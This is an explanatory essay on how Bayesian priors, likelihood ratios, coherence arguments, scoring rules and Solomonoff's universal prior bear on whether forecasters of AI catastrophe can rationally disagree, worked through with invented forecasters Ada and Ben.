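# Subjective and universal priors, and whether forecasters of AI risk can rationally disagree

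## What a forecast of AI catastrophe states, and how evidence should change it

A forecast of AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to AI causing a disaster for humanity as a whole, usually by some date such as the end of the century. People in the field often call this number "P(doom)". The label began as a joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. Published values cover almost the entire scale. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of making such forecasts, lists 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen, 10 to 20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 95% or more for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject.

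These people follow the same field and know many of the same arguments, and the essay compares them to a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and cannot agree whether the chance of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%. An onlooker would suspect that some of the doctors were reasoning badly. But cardiologists can start from the records of many earlier patients, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe have no earlier cases. Whether careful forecasters can differ so widely and all be rational depends on what a probability is and what probability each person starts from before considering the evidence.

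### Credences, priors and odds

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% is stating how confident she is, since she has no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. Philosophers call this a credence, the probability that a particular person assigns to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard account, which has two rules for credences. The first is that, at any one time, a person's credences in a set of possibilities must add up to 1 if the set covers every case and no two of them can both be true. Anyone who gives catastrophe 20% must therefore give its absence 80%. The second rule, conditionalization, applies when she learns something new. She lowers to zero her credence in every possibility that the new evidence excludes, and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they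 add up to 1 again. If she thought one of the remaining possibilities was twice as likely as another, she still does after the update.

A person's prior is the set of credences she holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. The credences she reaches today will be her prior for whatever she learns tomorrow. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that today's beliefs depend on yesterday's, and so on back to some initial belief. Evidence cannot supply that initial belief, because the rule for using evidence requires a prior.

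Two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. Ada's credence is 20% and Ben's is 1%. (Real gaps can be wider. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups of forecasters ended at 20% and 0.12%.) Ada's and Ben's credences are easier to compare as odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ada's odds are 0.20 to 0.80, or 1 to 4, and Ben's are 1 to 99, so her odds are about 25 times his.

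### One piece of evidence, two forecasters

Suppose a research team finds a warning sign in advanced AI systems. Ada and Ben agree that the sign had a 40% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it is not. By their estimates, the sign is eight times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 8.

Ada can work out her new credence by counting. Out of 100 futures she considers equally likely, 20 end in catastrophe. The sign appears in 8 of those 20 and in 4 of the other 80. Now that the sign has appeared, she rules out the 88 futures without it. Of the remaining 12, 8 end in catastrophe, so her credence rises from 20% to 67%. Ben considers catastrophe less likely, so his count uses 1,000 futures. Ten end in catastrophe. The sign appears in 4 of those 10 and, on average, in 49.5 of the other 990, so his credence rises from 1% to 4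 in 53.5, or 7.5%.

Odds shorten the calculation. Write H for the hypothesis that catastrophe is coming and E for the evidence. The probability of H given E is P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), the awkward quantity that asks how probable the evidence was overall, and leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

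Ada's odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. Ben's 1 to 99 become 8 to 99.

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper he wrote during the Second World War, the mathematician Alan Turing (2015) called this the factor principle and based nearly all his uses of probability in codebreaking on it. His teaching example starts from the same odds as Ada's, 1 to 4. He supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. He says these figures are no doubt hopelessly inaccurate. Learning that a man died in bed has a likelihood ratio of 8/3, which raises the odds of heart failure to 2 to 3. Turing then adds two more facts about the man, with ratios of 2.4 and 10. The three ratios multiply to 64, so the final odds are 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

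Multiplying the ratios in this way is valid only if the facts are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Turing states this assumption explicitly, but it is easy to violate in arguments about AI. For example, a forecaster who multiplies together the ratios from ten articles about one laboratory experiment treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence and will end up far too confident.

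### Counting evidence in bits

Turing preferred to add logarithms rather than multiply long strings of factors, and the same method works here with base 2. The log-odds of a claim in bits are the base-2 logarithm of its odds, so adding one bit doubles the odds and subtracting one halves them. Even odds are 0 bits. Ada's 1 to 4 is −2 bits and Ben's 1 to 99 is −6.6 bits, a gap of 4.6 bits. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 adds 3 bits to anyone's log-odds. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* argues for this scale mainly on the grounds that the strength of a piece of evidence should not depend on how confident a person was beforehand.

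If the research team makes a second and a third discovery, each independent of the others and also worth 3 bits, the two forecasts change as follows.

| Shared evidence so far | Ada | Ben | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (−2.0 bits) | 1% (−6.6 bits) | 19 | 4.6 |
| One finding | 67% (+1.0 bits) | 7.5% (−3.6 bits) | 59 | 4.6 |
| Two findings | 94% (+4.0 bits) | 39% (−0.6 bits) | 55 | 4.6 |
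| Three findings | 99% (+7.0 bits) | 84% (+2.4 bits) | 15 | 4.6 |

Ada and Ben respond identically to each finding, and her odds remain 25 times his throughout, although on the percentage scale the first finding seems to drive them apart and the third to bring them together. Percentages are especially misleading near the ends of the scale. Going from 11% down to 10% is a change of about 0.15 bits, while going from 1% down to one in a million is a change of more than 13 bits, although each is a drop of roughly one percentage point. Forecasters who disagree over whether the risk is 1% or 0.1% differ by 3.3 bits, which is more than the evidence from the warning sign, even though the gap may look small in percentages.

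The example assumes that Ada and Ben agree about the likelihood ratio, but real forecasters may not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), people with different priors can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data if, for instance, the hypothesis logically implies the data, or if they know how often such data occur when the hypothesis is true. Scientists often design experiments to meet one of these conditions, so that any remaining dispute over the result comes down to priors. Nobody can design such an experiment for the end of the century, and the 40% and 5% in the example are judgements, like the priors.

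Turing ran into a related difficulty with ciphers. Three intercepted messages all had the same pair of letters in the 17th and 18th places, and he wanted to estimate the odds that this was a rule of the cipher. His prior was one in five million, which he based on what he called guesses. The three messages still raised the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. He then warned that the argument was "to some extent fallacious", because it compared the rule only with pure chance. The pair might have been fixed for that day only, or it might have stood for a common pair of letters in a simple substitution, and he thought the list of such alternatives was endless.

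"No catastrophe" likewise covers many possible futures, including some in which the warning sign appears and engineers repair the fault, some in which the sign turns out to be harmless, and some in which governments halt the work. The probability of the sign given no catastrophe is the average of its probability in each of these futures, weighted by how likely each one is. If Ada and Ben weigh them differently, they will disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the starting odds. This is still a disagreement about priors, but about priors on more specific possibilities, and it means that the same finding need not be worth 3 bits to both of them.

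### Where a gap of 4.6 bits can come from

Ada may know more than Ben, or know different things. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine two friends, Scott and Fred, who lose heavily at roulette because the ball lands on 0 abnormally often. Fred blames bad luck. Scott suspects foul play because he knows some of the casino's employees and has heard rumours of corruption at the tables. Both beliefs are reasonable given what each man knows. Similarly, Ada and Ben could both have started at 1% if Ada has seen test results with a likelihood ratio of 25 that Ben has not. Once she shows him the results and he accepts her reading of them, their estimates will agree.

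They may also be forecasting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe for its participants as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years, starting before 2100, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Many people who talk about AI catastrophe mean something broader. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts extinction as a useful concept but points out that analysts are at least as concerned about other outcomes that would be similarly bad. Suppose that by "catastrophe" Ada means that AI systems take control of the world away from people, and Ben means that everybody dies. If Ada thinks that one such takeover in twenty would kill everybody, and that AI would not cause extinction in any other way, her credence in Ben's event is 20% ×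 1/20, or 1%, so she and Ben do not disagree. Among the Institute's forecasters, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a question about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. That question also changed the time span, so the closer agreement cannot be attributed to the broader set of outcomes alone.

A forecast can also reflect mistakes or unfinished reasoning. Ben might give a 10% chance to a permanent AI takeover this century, agree that half of such takeovers would count as catastrophes on his own definition, and still give catastrophe only a 1% chance. He has not noticed that his other credences commit him to at least 5%. Pointing this out should lead him to revise at least one of these numbers, but it doesn't settle which. Much unfinished reasoning is nobody's fault. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that full consistency would require perfect logical updating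 at every moment, which no human can manage, and they treat it as an ideal to aim for.

The remaining possibility is that Ada and Ben started from different priors. In that case, her odds are still higher than his after they have pooled their information, agreed on a definition and checked each other's working, because her odds were higher at the outset. Some of the reasoning recorded by the Forecasting Research Institute fits this pattern. The sceptical forecasters tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried ones from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. But these starting points rest partly on evidence about history, which a person could learn or misread, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from priors in the strict sense.

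A real gap between forecasts probably has several causes, and we can measure in bits how much each contributes. Suppose Ada adopts Ben's narrower definition and her credence falls from 20% to 10%, which removes 1.2 of the 4.6 bits between them. She then tells Ben of a finding he had missed, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and he rises from 1% to 3.9%, which removes another 2 bits. If neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning, differing priors have to explain the remaining gap of about 1.5 bits, a factor of 2.75 in the odds.

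The remedy for a disagreement depends on its source. People can resolve differences of information and of definition by talking for long enough, at least where no secrecy prevents it, and these differences don't make anyone irrational in the meantime. An inconsistency is a fault in the person who has it, and reasoning that nobody has had time to finish reflects a limit on what people can do. Of these sources, only a difference in priors raises a hard question about rational disagreement. If Ada and Ben have the same evidence, mean the same event and make no mistakes, can they both be rational when Ada puts its probability at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%?

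One answer is that a prior belongs to the observer who holds it and any coherent starting point is permissible, so Ada and Ben can both be right to start where they did. The other is that the lengths of computer programs determine the right prior, with shorter programs receiving more weight, as in the universal prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. If that prior really is the same for everyone, at most one of them started in the right place.

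## Subjective probability: what it means for a probability to belong to an observer

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed the view that a person may start from any coherent prior. The American statistician Leonard Savage turned it into a general theory of decision in the 1950s. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sketches the position that most Bayesians now take from these three, that rationality requires coherent credences and updating by conditionalization but leaves the prior free. A person's prior expresses her assumptions about how the world behaves, and nobody can justify those assumptions in any absolute sense.

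### Credences as dispositions to bet

De Finetti measured a person's credence by the price at which they would trade a ticket. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if an AI system causes a nationwide blackout this decade, and nothing otherwise. If Ada would buy the ticket for anything under £20 and sell it for anything over £20, her credence in the blackout is 20%. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that de Finetti justified probabilities for one-off events by the coherence of a person's degrees of belief, and needed no assumption about repetition.

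Ramsey thought bets for money were too crude a measure of belief, since people value an extra pound differently and some dislike betting. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" he described a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Suppose the right road is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and he is 80% confident of his choice. Asking would gain him 2 units on average (20% of 10), so he will cross the field only if he minds the trouble less than he values those 2 units. The most trouble he would take to ask therefore shows how confident he is.

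The ticket cannot measure Ada's credence in human extinction. She may think extinction 20% likely and still pay nothing for £100 that arrives when everyone is dead. Savage dealt with such cases by supposing hypothetical bets whose prizes are worth the same however the world turns out, but it is hard to describe a prize that keeps its value when nobody is left to enjoy it. One way around this is to give Ada £100 now in return for a promise to repay £125 if humanity survives. At 20% credence in extinction, her expected repayment is £100. The terms she would accept also depend on interest rates and on what she would do with the money, so they measure her credence only roughly.

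Ramsey moved away from treating a credence as a quantity in the mind to be measured. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced that psychological reading with a condition of consistency, on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Ada's 20% is then the weight the blackout must have for her choices to be consistent with one another.

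### Why the weights must be coherent

A third invented forecaster, Carl, has a credence of 30% that the blackout will happen and 80% that it won't. He will pay £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens and £80 for a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he spends £110 to collect £100 and loses £10 whatever happens. If his credences were 20% and 70%, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from him for £90, and he would again lose £10 because he would owe £100 on one of them. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Carl is safe from a Dutch book on these tickets only if his credences add up to 100%. More generally, a bookmaker can build a Dutch book against someone only if their credences break the rules of probability.

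The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to updating. Suppose Ada has the same figures for the blackout as she had for catastrophe in the warning sign example. The sign appeared in 12 of the 100 futures she counted, so her credence that it will appear is 12%. If it does, conditionalization would raise her credence in a blackout from 20% to two-thirds. If she plans to raise it only to 50%, a bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her two bets in advance, both fair by her own credences.

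She pays him £100 for a ticket that pays £150 if the blackout happens, and he promises a refund if the sign does not appear. She also pays him £3 for a ticket that pays £25 if the sign appears. If there is no sign, she gets her £100 back and has lost £3. If there is a sign, she collects £25, but she now values the blackout ticket at only £75 and sells it back to him at that price. She has lost £25 on the blackout ticket and gained £22 on the other, so she is again down £3. If she had planned to follow conditionalization, she would have wanted £100 for the blackout ticket, and he would have made no profit.

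Ben puts the probability of the blackout at 1%, and Ada puts it at 20%. A dealer could buy the £100 ticket from Ben for £1, sell it to Ada for £20, and make £19 without risk. But neither Ben nor Ada is sure to lose. Ada comes out £80 ahead if the blackout happens, Ben keeps his £1 if it doesn't, and each considers their own bet at least fair. A Dutch book shows that one person's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but two people can disagree without either being inconsistent.

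Rathmanner and Hutter do not regard the Dutch book argument as rigorous, because it assumes that beliefs alone determine how someone bets. A poker player who is bluffing can rationally bet far more than he believes his hand is worth. Rathmanner and Hutter prefer a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, which does not involve money. Cox assumed that a real number can represent a degree of belief, that belief in a claim's negation depends only on belief in the claim, and that belief in "B and C" depends only on belief in B and belief in C given B. Together with a smoothness condition, these assumptions imply the usual rules of probability. Someone who will say only that the risk is between 1% and 20% can reject the first assumption. Those who accept it still need to get a prior from elsewhere, because Cox's theorem provides only the rules for using one.

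### What you know and where you started

A coin has landed under a cup. Ada has looked and seen heads, so her credence in heads is 100%, while Ben, who has not looked, has a credence of 50% in the same outcome. De Finetti took such cases as the model for all of probability. In the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist* reprints with a commentary, he wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and classed belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston and witches. He wrote that what matters is the extent of our own knowledge and ignorance. A person who has not computed the 2,001st digit of π is uncertain about it, even though the digit is fixed and anyone can compute it.

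Some of his fellow Bayesians would not go that far. Harold Jeffreys, whom the same commentary quotes, denied that the 10,000th digit of *e* has a probability of 0.1 of being a 5, arguing that mathematics already makes it certain or impossible. But almost everyone accepts that people who have made different observations can reasonably hold different credences, as Scott and Fred did at the roulette table. Rathmanner and Hutter also have the two friends draw from an urn containing an unknown mix of black and white balls. Fred draws 50 white and 20 black, replacing each ball, while Scott draws 30 white and 40 black. Fred will think the urn is mostly white, and Scott that it is slightly more black than white. If they pool their results, they have 80 white and 60 black, and their disagreement disappears.

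Two people who see the same evidence are sure to agree only if they started with the same probabilities. Suppose Fred started by treating every proportion of white balls as equally likely, while Scott started as confident in an even mix as if he had already seen 500 white balls and 500 black. After both see the same 140 draws, 80 of them white, Fred's probability that the next ball is white is 81/142, or 57%, and Scott's is 580/1,140, or 51%.

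A person's credence can therefore depend on both her information and her prior, and only the dependence on her prior is disputed. Rathmanner and Hutter defend subjective probability almost entirely with cases where people have different information, which is why they can call themselves subjectivists and also recommend one universal prior. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage also allow priors to differ from person to person.

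### Other things a probability can be

A physical chance is a property of a thing or process and would be the same if nobody held any beliefs. An example is the even chance that a radioactive atom decays within its half-life. Rathmanner and Hutter doubt that many everyday examples are physical chances. They point out that the result of a coin toss is all but settled once the coin leaves the hand, and that 50% describes the ignorance of the people watching. A long-run frequency is the proportion of cases in which something happens, and it needs many similar cases. Even a horse race fits this definition poorly, because no earlier race had the same horse at the same age on the same track in the same weather. Ada's 20% for AI catastrophe is neither a measured physical chance nor a counted frequency.

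Two other accounts treat probability as a matter of evidence, as de Finetti did, but leave less to the individual. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that the support evidence gives to a hypothesis is a logical relation between them, comparable to the validity of a deduction. For draws from an urn with two colours, his later system set the probability that the next ball is white at (w + λ/2) / (n + λ), where w is the number of white balls in n draws and λ governs how slowly one learns from experience. With λ = 2 the formula gives Fred's 57% and with λ = 1,000 it gives Scott's 51%. Carnap found no logical reason that would fix λ for everyone, so the freedom in the prior came back as freedom in a parameter. (Hilary Putnam attacked the programme on another ground, that no computable method could learn every computable pattern.)

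The physicist E. T. Jaynes, the best-known objective Bayesian, agreed that probabilities describe a state of knowledge and may differ between people who know different things. But he insisted that two people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, so on his view at least one of Ada and Ben has made a mistake. To find the right prior, he used the symmetries of a problem and a rule that spreads probability as evenly as the available information allows.

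### The cube factory

The oldest rule for finding a prior without personal judgement is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability if you have no reason to favour one over another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen tested it with an imaginary factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If that is all you know about the cubes, what is the probability that the next one has a side of 1 centimetre or less?

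If every side length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a side of at most 1 centimetre also has a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, and the factory's cubes have volumes of up to 8. If every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8, and if every face area is equally likely, it is 1/4. The question and the cubes are the same each time, and an observer who knows nothing more about the cubes has no reason to treat lengths rather than volumes as equally likely. Going from 1/2 to 1/8 takes the log-odds from 0 to −2.8 bits, so the choice of description changes them by nearly as much as the warning sign did for Ada and Ben.

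Jaynes's appeal to symmetry helps a little. If you don't know even the units, your probabilities should not change when someone rescales the measurements. The prior with this property gives equal probability to each doubling of size, and it gives the same answer whether you measure length or volume. But it cannot extend down to zero, because that range contains infinitely many doublings. If the smallest cube has a side of half a centimetre, the answer is 1/2. If the smallest has a side of an eighth of a centimetre, the answer is 3/4. The answer therefore depends on the size of the smallest cube, which you didn't know either.

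Forecasters of AI catastrophe face the same difficulty when they choose how to describe the possible outcomes. If a forecaster treats "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as equally likely, catastrophe gets 50%. If she divides "no catastrophe" into repaired faults, false alarms and halted work, and treats all four outcomes as equally likely, catastrophe gets 25%. The Cosmos Institute essay makes a similar point with an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Before anyone can estimate the probability of extinction through AI, she must decide whether to class it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each class suggests a different probability. Hájek concluded that subjectivists share this problem with those who define probability by frequency. A subjectivist can answer that she is free to choose a description and take responsibility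 for it, but then she cannot claim that her ignorance determined the choice.

### Does anything go?

If coherence is the only requirement, a person can meet it and still hold absurd beliefs. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. No bookmaker could build a Dutch book against someone who made this forecast, provided they also gave 20% to no landing and kept their other credences coherent.

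Subjectivists reply that coherence is a stricter requirement than it seems. A person's credence in a landing has to fit her credences about radio signals, the distances between stars and the reliability of astronomers, and few people could assign it 80% without giving up a belief they are much surer of. This constrains ordinary believers, but it is a weaker constraint on someone willing to hold strange beliefs that are consistent with each other.

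Many Bayesians therefore add a rule that ties credences to known chances. If Ada knows that an atom has an even chance of decaying in the next hour, and knows nothing else relevant, her credence that it will decay should be 50%. Lewis argued that rationality requires following this rule, which philosophers call the Principal Principle. De Finetti could not have stated it this way, since he denied that chances exist. The rule applies only when the chance is known, and nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe.

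The remaining reply is that forecasts can be checked against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things to which she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone in a city where it rains on 30% of days can forecast 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Here are five of Ada's forecasts on ordinary questions.

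| Ada's forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | 0.01 |
| 80% | Happened | 0.04 |
| 60% | Did not happen | 0.36 |
| 20% | Did not happen | 0.04 |
| 10% | Did not happen | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.46, so her Brier score is 0.092. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

The score also gives Ada a reason to report what she thinks. If her credence is 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 from saying so and 0.17 from saying either 10% or 30%. De Finetti came to prefer this kind of squared penalty to betting for measuring credences, and it exposes incoherence just as surely. Carl, with his 30% and 80%, has a total squared error of 1.13 if the blackout happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. With 25% and 75%, his error would have been lower in either case, at 1.125 or 0.125, and he could have known this beforehand.

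### Why scoring stops short of catastrophe

If the century ends without an AI catastrophe, Ada's error is 0.04 and Ben's is 0.0001. If it ends in extinction, Ada's is 0.64 and Ben's is 0.98, but no one would be left to compare them. A safe century would give Ben the better score, but it would be only weak evidence for his forecast over hers, because Ada also thought safety the likelier outcome. She gave it 80% and he gave it 99%, so the likelihood ratio in his favour is less than 1.25, or about 0.3 bits. Calibration does not help either, because people can check it only across a large batch of forecasts. The Cosmos Institute essay correctly objects that no outcome could show a 30% forecast of doom to be wrong, but the same is true of any single forecast strictly between 0 and 100%.

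Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's record on other questions cannot stand in, mainly because skill may not carry over. Someone who predicted that aliens were about to land would not persuade anyone by citing a fine record on elections. They also argue that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. Their example has two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that she reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. They differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so their average Brier scores differ by about three ten-millionths. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that one would need roughly a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better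 score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, one would need about a hundred million.

These totals are enormous in good part because of the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the results outweighs the difference between them, and 99% of the questions have no bearing on rare risks. If both answered the same thousand questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, the cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to occur, when about five would. Her rival would then have the better Brier score about 95% of the time. A patient organiser could therefore find out who overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether someone who judges rare storms and coups well also judges AI catastrophe well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds on that point.

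### Numbers for public policy

On the subjective view, Ada's 20% and Ben's 1% each report a state of belief. The two numbers do not contradict each other, any more than two people's different preferences do, and if each is coherent and updates by conditionalization, neither has broken any rule the view contains. (Some philosophers, the permissivists, accept that the same evidence can support more than one rational credence without accepting that every coherent prior will do.)

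Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this description but object to what people do with the numbers. They see three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. She can argue inductively from a record of similar cases, as a car insurer does. For AI catastrophe, they say, the proposed comparisons (the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution, deadly accidents) give no information about whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. She can argue deductively from a theory. Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with the frequency of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Or she can offer her own judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They do not count this as an independent justification, because a judgement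 based on neither records nor theory has nothing to summarise.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to subjective forecasts of AI risk in private decisions or academic work. But they think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could accept, and that a stranger's unexplained credence is not one. They also doubt that officials and forecasters mean the same thing by the same number. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because her probability of doom was only 15%, which is about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

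The usual reply is that a decision depends on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a measure costs £10 billion and would halve the chance of a survivable AI disaster that would cost £1,000 billion. On average, the measure is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. A government that adopts it for this reason acts as if the chance were above 2%, and one that rejects it for lack of evidence acts as if the chance were lower. Refusing to name a number does not avoid the choice, and it makes the assumption harder to criticise. Narayanan and Kapoor make such an assumption when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay objected that if forecasts are as unreliable as they say, they cannot be confident in this claim either.

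The Cosmos Institute essay answers that institutions often act without an overall probability. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one. They can also fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and set observable thresholds for doing more. Some of these decisions don't require a specific forecast. If the measure cost £2 billion instead of £10 billion, it would pay for itself at any chance above 0.4%, so Ada at 20% and Ben at 1% could both vote for it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. But choosing that range still requires a judgement about probability, though a rougher one, because no budget covers every danger that someone takes seriously.

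The case for weights does not show that Ben or the government should adopt Ada's. If her 20% depends partly on her prior, Ben has no reason to adopt it just because she reports it. If she explains her likelihood ratios, they are more useful to him than the 20%, because he can apply them to his own odds or dispute them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasts should come with an account of the evidence and the method. But if Ada is above 2% and Ben below it after all the evidence is in, the £10 billion measure is still undecided. Someone then has to choose whose prior the public will act on, and Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage offer no rule for choosing between two coherent priors.

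## The universal prior: probability from the length of programs

If there were one prior that everybody ought to start from, nobody would have to choose between Ada's and Ben's. Solomonoff (1964) proposed a candidate in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. Like Carnap, he wanted to measure how strongly past observations support a prediction, but he based his measure on the theory of computation. His proposal gives a high prior probability to data that a short program can produce and a low one to data that only long programs can produce. He admitted that he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the idea rigorous around 1970.

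### Data as a string of bits

Solomonoff's method takes data as a string of 0s and 1s and treats every question about the future as a question about which bits come next. For example, someone could write 0 for each day the sun rises and 1 for each day it doesn't, then ask how probable it is that the next bit after a long run of zeros is 0. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any problem of inductive inference can be put this way, including ones that don't look like forecasting, such as sorting objects into classes. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that we can turn something like the state of the stock market into bits in many ways, and that the predictions can depend on which one we pick.

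### Turing machines and the length of a program

The theory assumes that programs run on the simplest kind of computer, a Turing machine. Turing described this imaginary device in 1936, modelling it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes it as having an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. At each step the machine is in one of a finite number of states. The state and the scanned symbol determine whether the head writes a symbol or moves one square, and which state comes next.

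According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure, given enough time and tape. Nobody can prove this, because it connects a mathematical definition with an informal idea. The main evidence is that very different systems, including Python, C and the video game Minecraft, can compute exactly the same things.

Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate all the others. The input to a universal machine is a code for the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's own input. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is limited. A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, so to measure the length of programs we have to pick one, called the reference machine. For now, we assume that everyone uses the same one.

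The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on the reference machine. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have complexity close to a million bits or more. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Kolmogorov published the idea in 1965, but Solomonoff had already used a version of it in 1960.

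### Adding up the programs

Imagine that we feed the reference machine random bits by tossing a fair coin. It takes in the bits one at a time and prints its output as it goes, without ever erasing anything. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, defines the universal prior of a string x as the probability that the machine's output will start with x. Three tosses have a 1/8 chance of spelling out any given three-bit program, and n tosses have a 2^(−n) chance of spelling out a given n-bit program. Adding up these chances gives the formula

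M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x

A program is minimal for x if removing its last bit would stop the machine from printing all of x. This condition prevents double counting. If the input 10 is enough to make the machine print x, then so are 100 and 101, but the probability of tossing 10 already includes the probability of tossing 100 or 101.

It follows that no minimal program for x begins with another one, and this keeps the sum from exceeding 1. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be drawn as a line and written in binary. The program 0 gets the half of the line where the numbers begin 0.0, the program 10 gets the quarter where they begin 0.10, and 11 gets the quarter where they begin 0.11. A program of n bits gets a stretch of length 2^(−n), and two stretches overlap only if one program begins with the other. The minimal programs for x therefore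 occupy separate stretches, whose lengths add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. If every string counted as a separate program, the two one-bit strings would already add up to 1, the four two-bit strings would add another 1, and the sum would grow without limit.

We predict by conditionalizing on the data, which here means removing the programs whose output conflicts with it. After we have seen x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 means x followed by a 0.

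### A machine with three programs

Here is a toy machine that can run only three programs.

| Program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000000000… (zeros for ever) | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0000111111… (four zeros, then ones) | 1/4 |
| 11 | 0101010101… (alternating) | 1/4 |

All three outputs start with 0, so a first 0 rules out none of the programs. A second 0 rules out program 11 and leaves a total weight of 3/4. The other two programs both print 0 in third and fourth place, so the total weight after 0000 is still 3/4. The program that prints a fifth 0 has weight 1/2, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that the next bit is 1, which is what program 10 prints.

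Program 10 is one bit longer than program 0, so it stays one bit behind in log-odds as long as both fit the data. The three zeros that followed the first one did not change this gap.

The toy machine is not universal. It gives probability zero to any string that begins with 1, so a prior based on it could not be updated on such a string. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, including at least one for every sequence that any computer could print. Neth illustrates the difference in program length with Python code, in which two short lines print zeros for ever, while printing ten zeros and then ones also needs a counter and a second loop.

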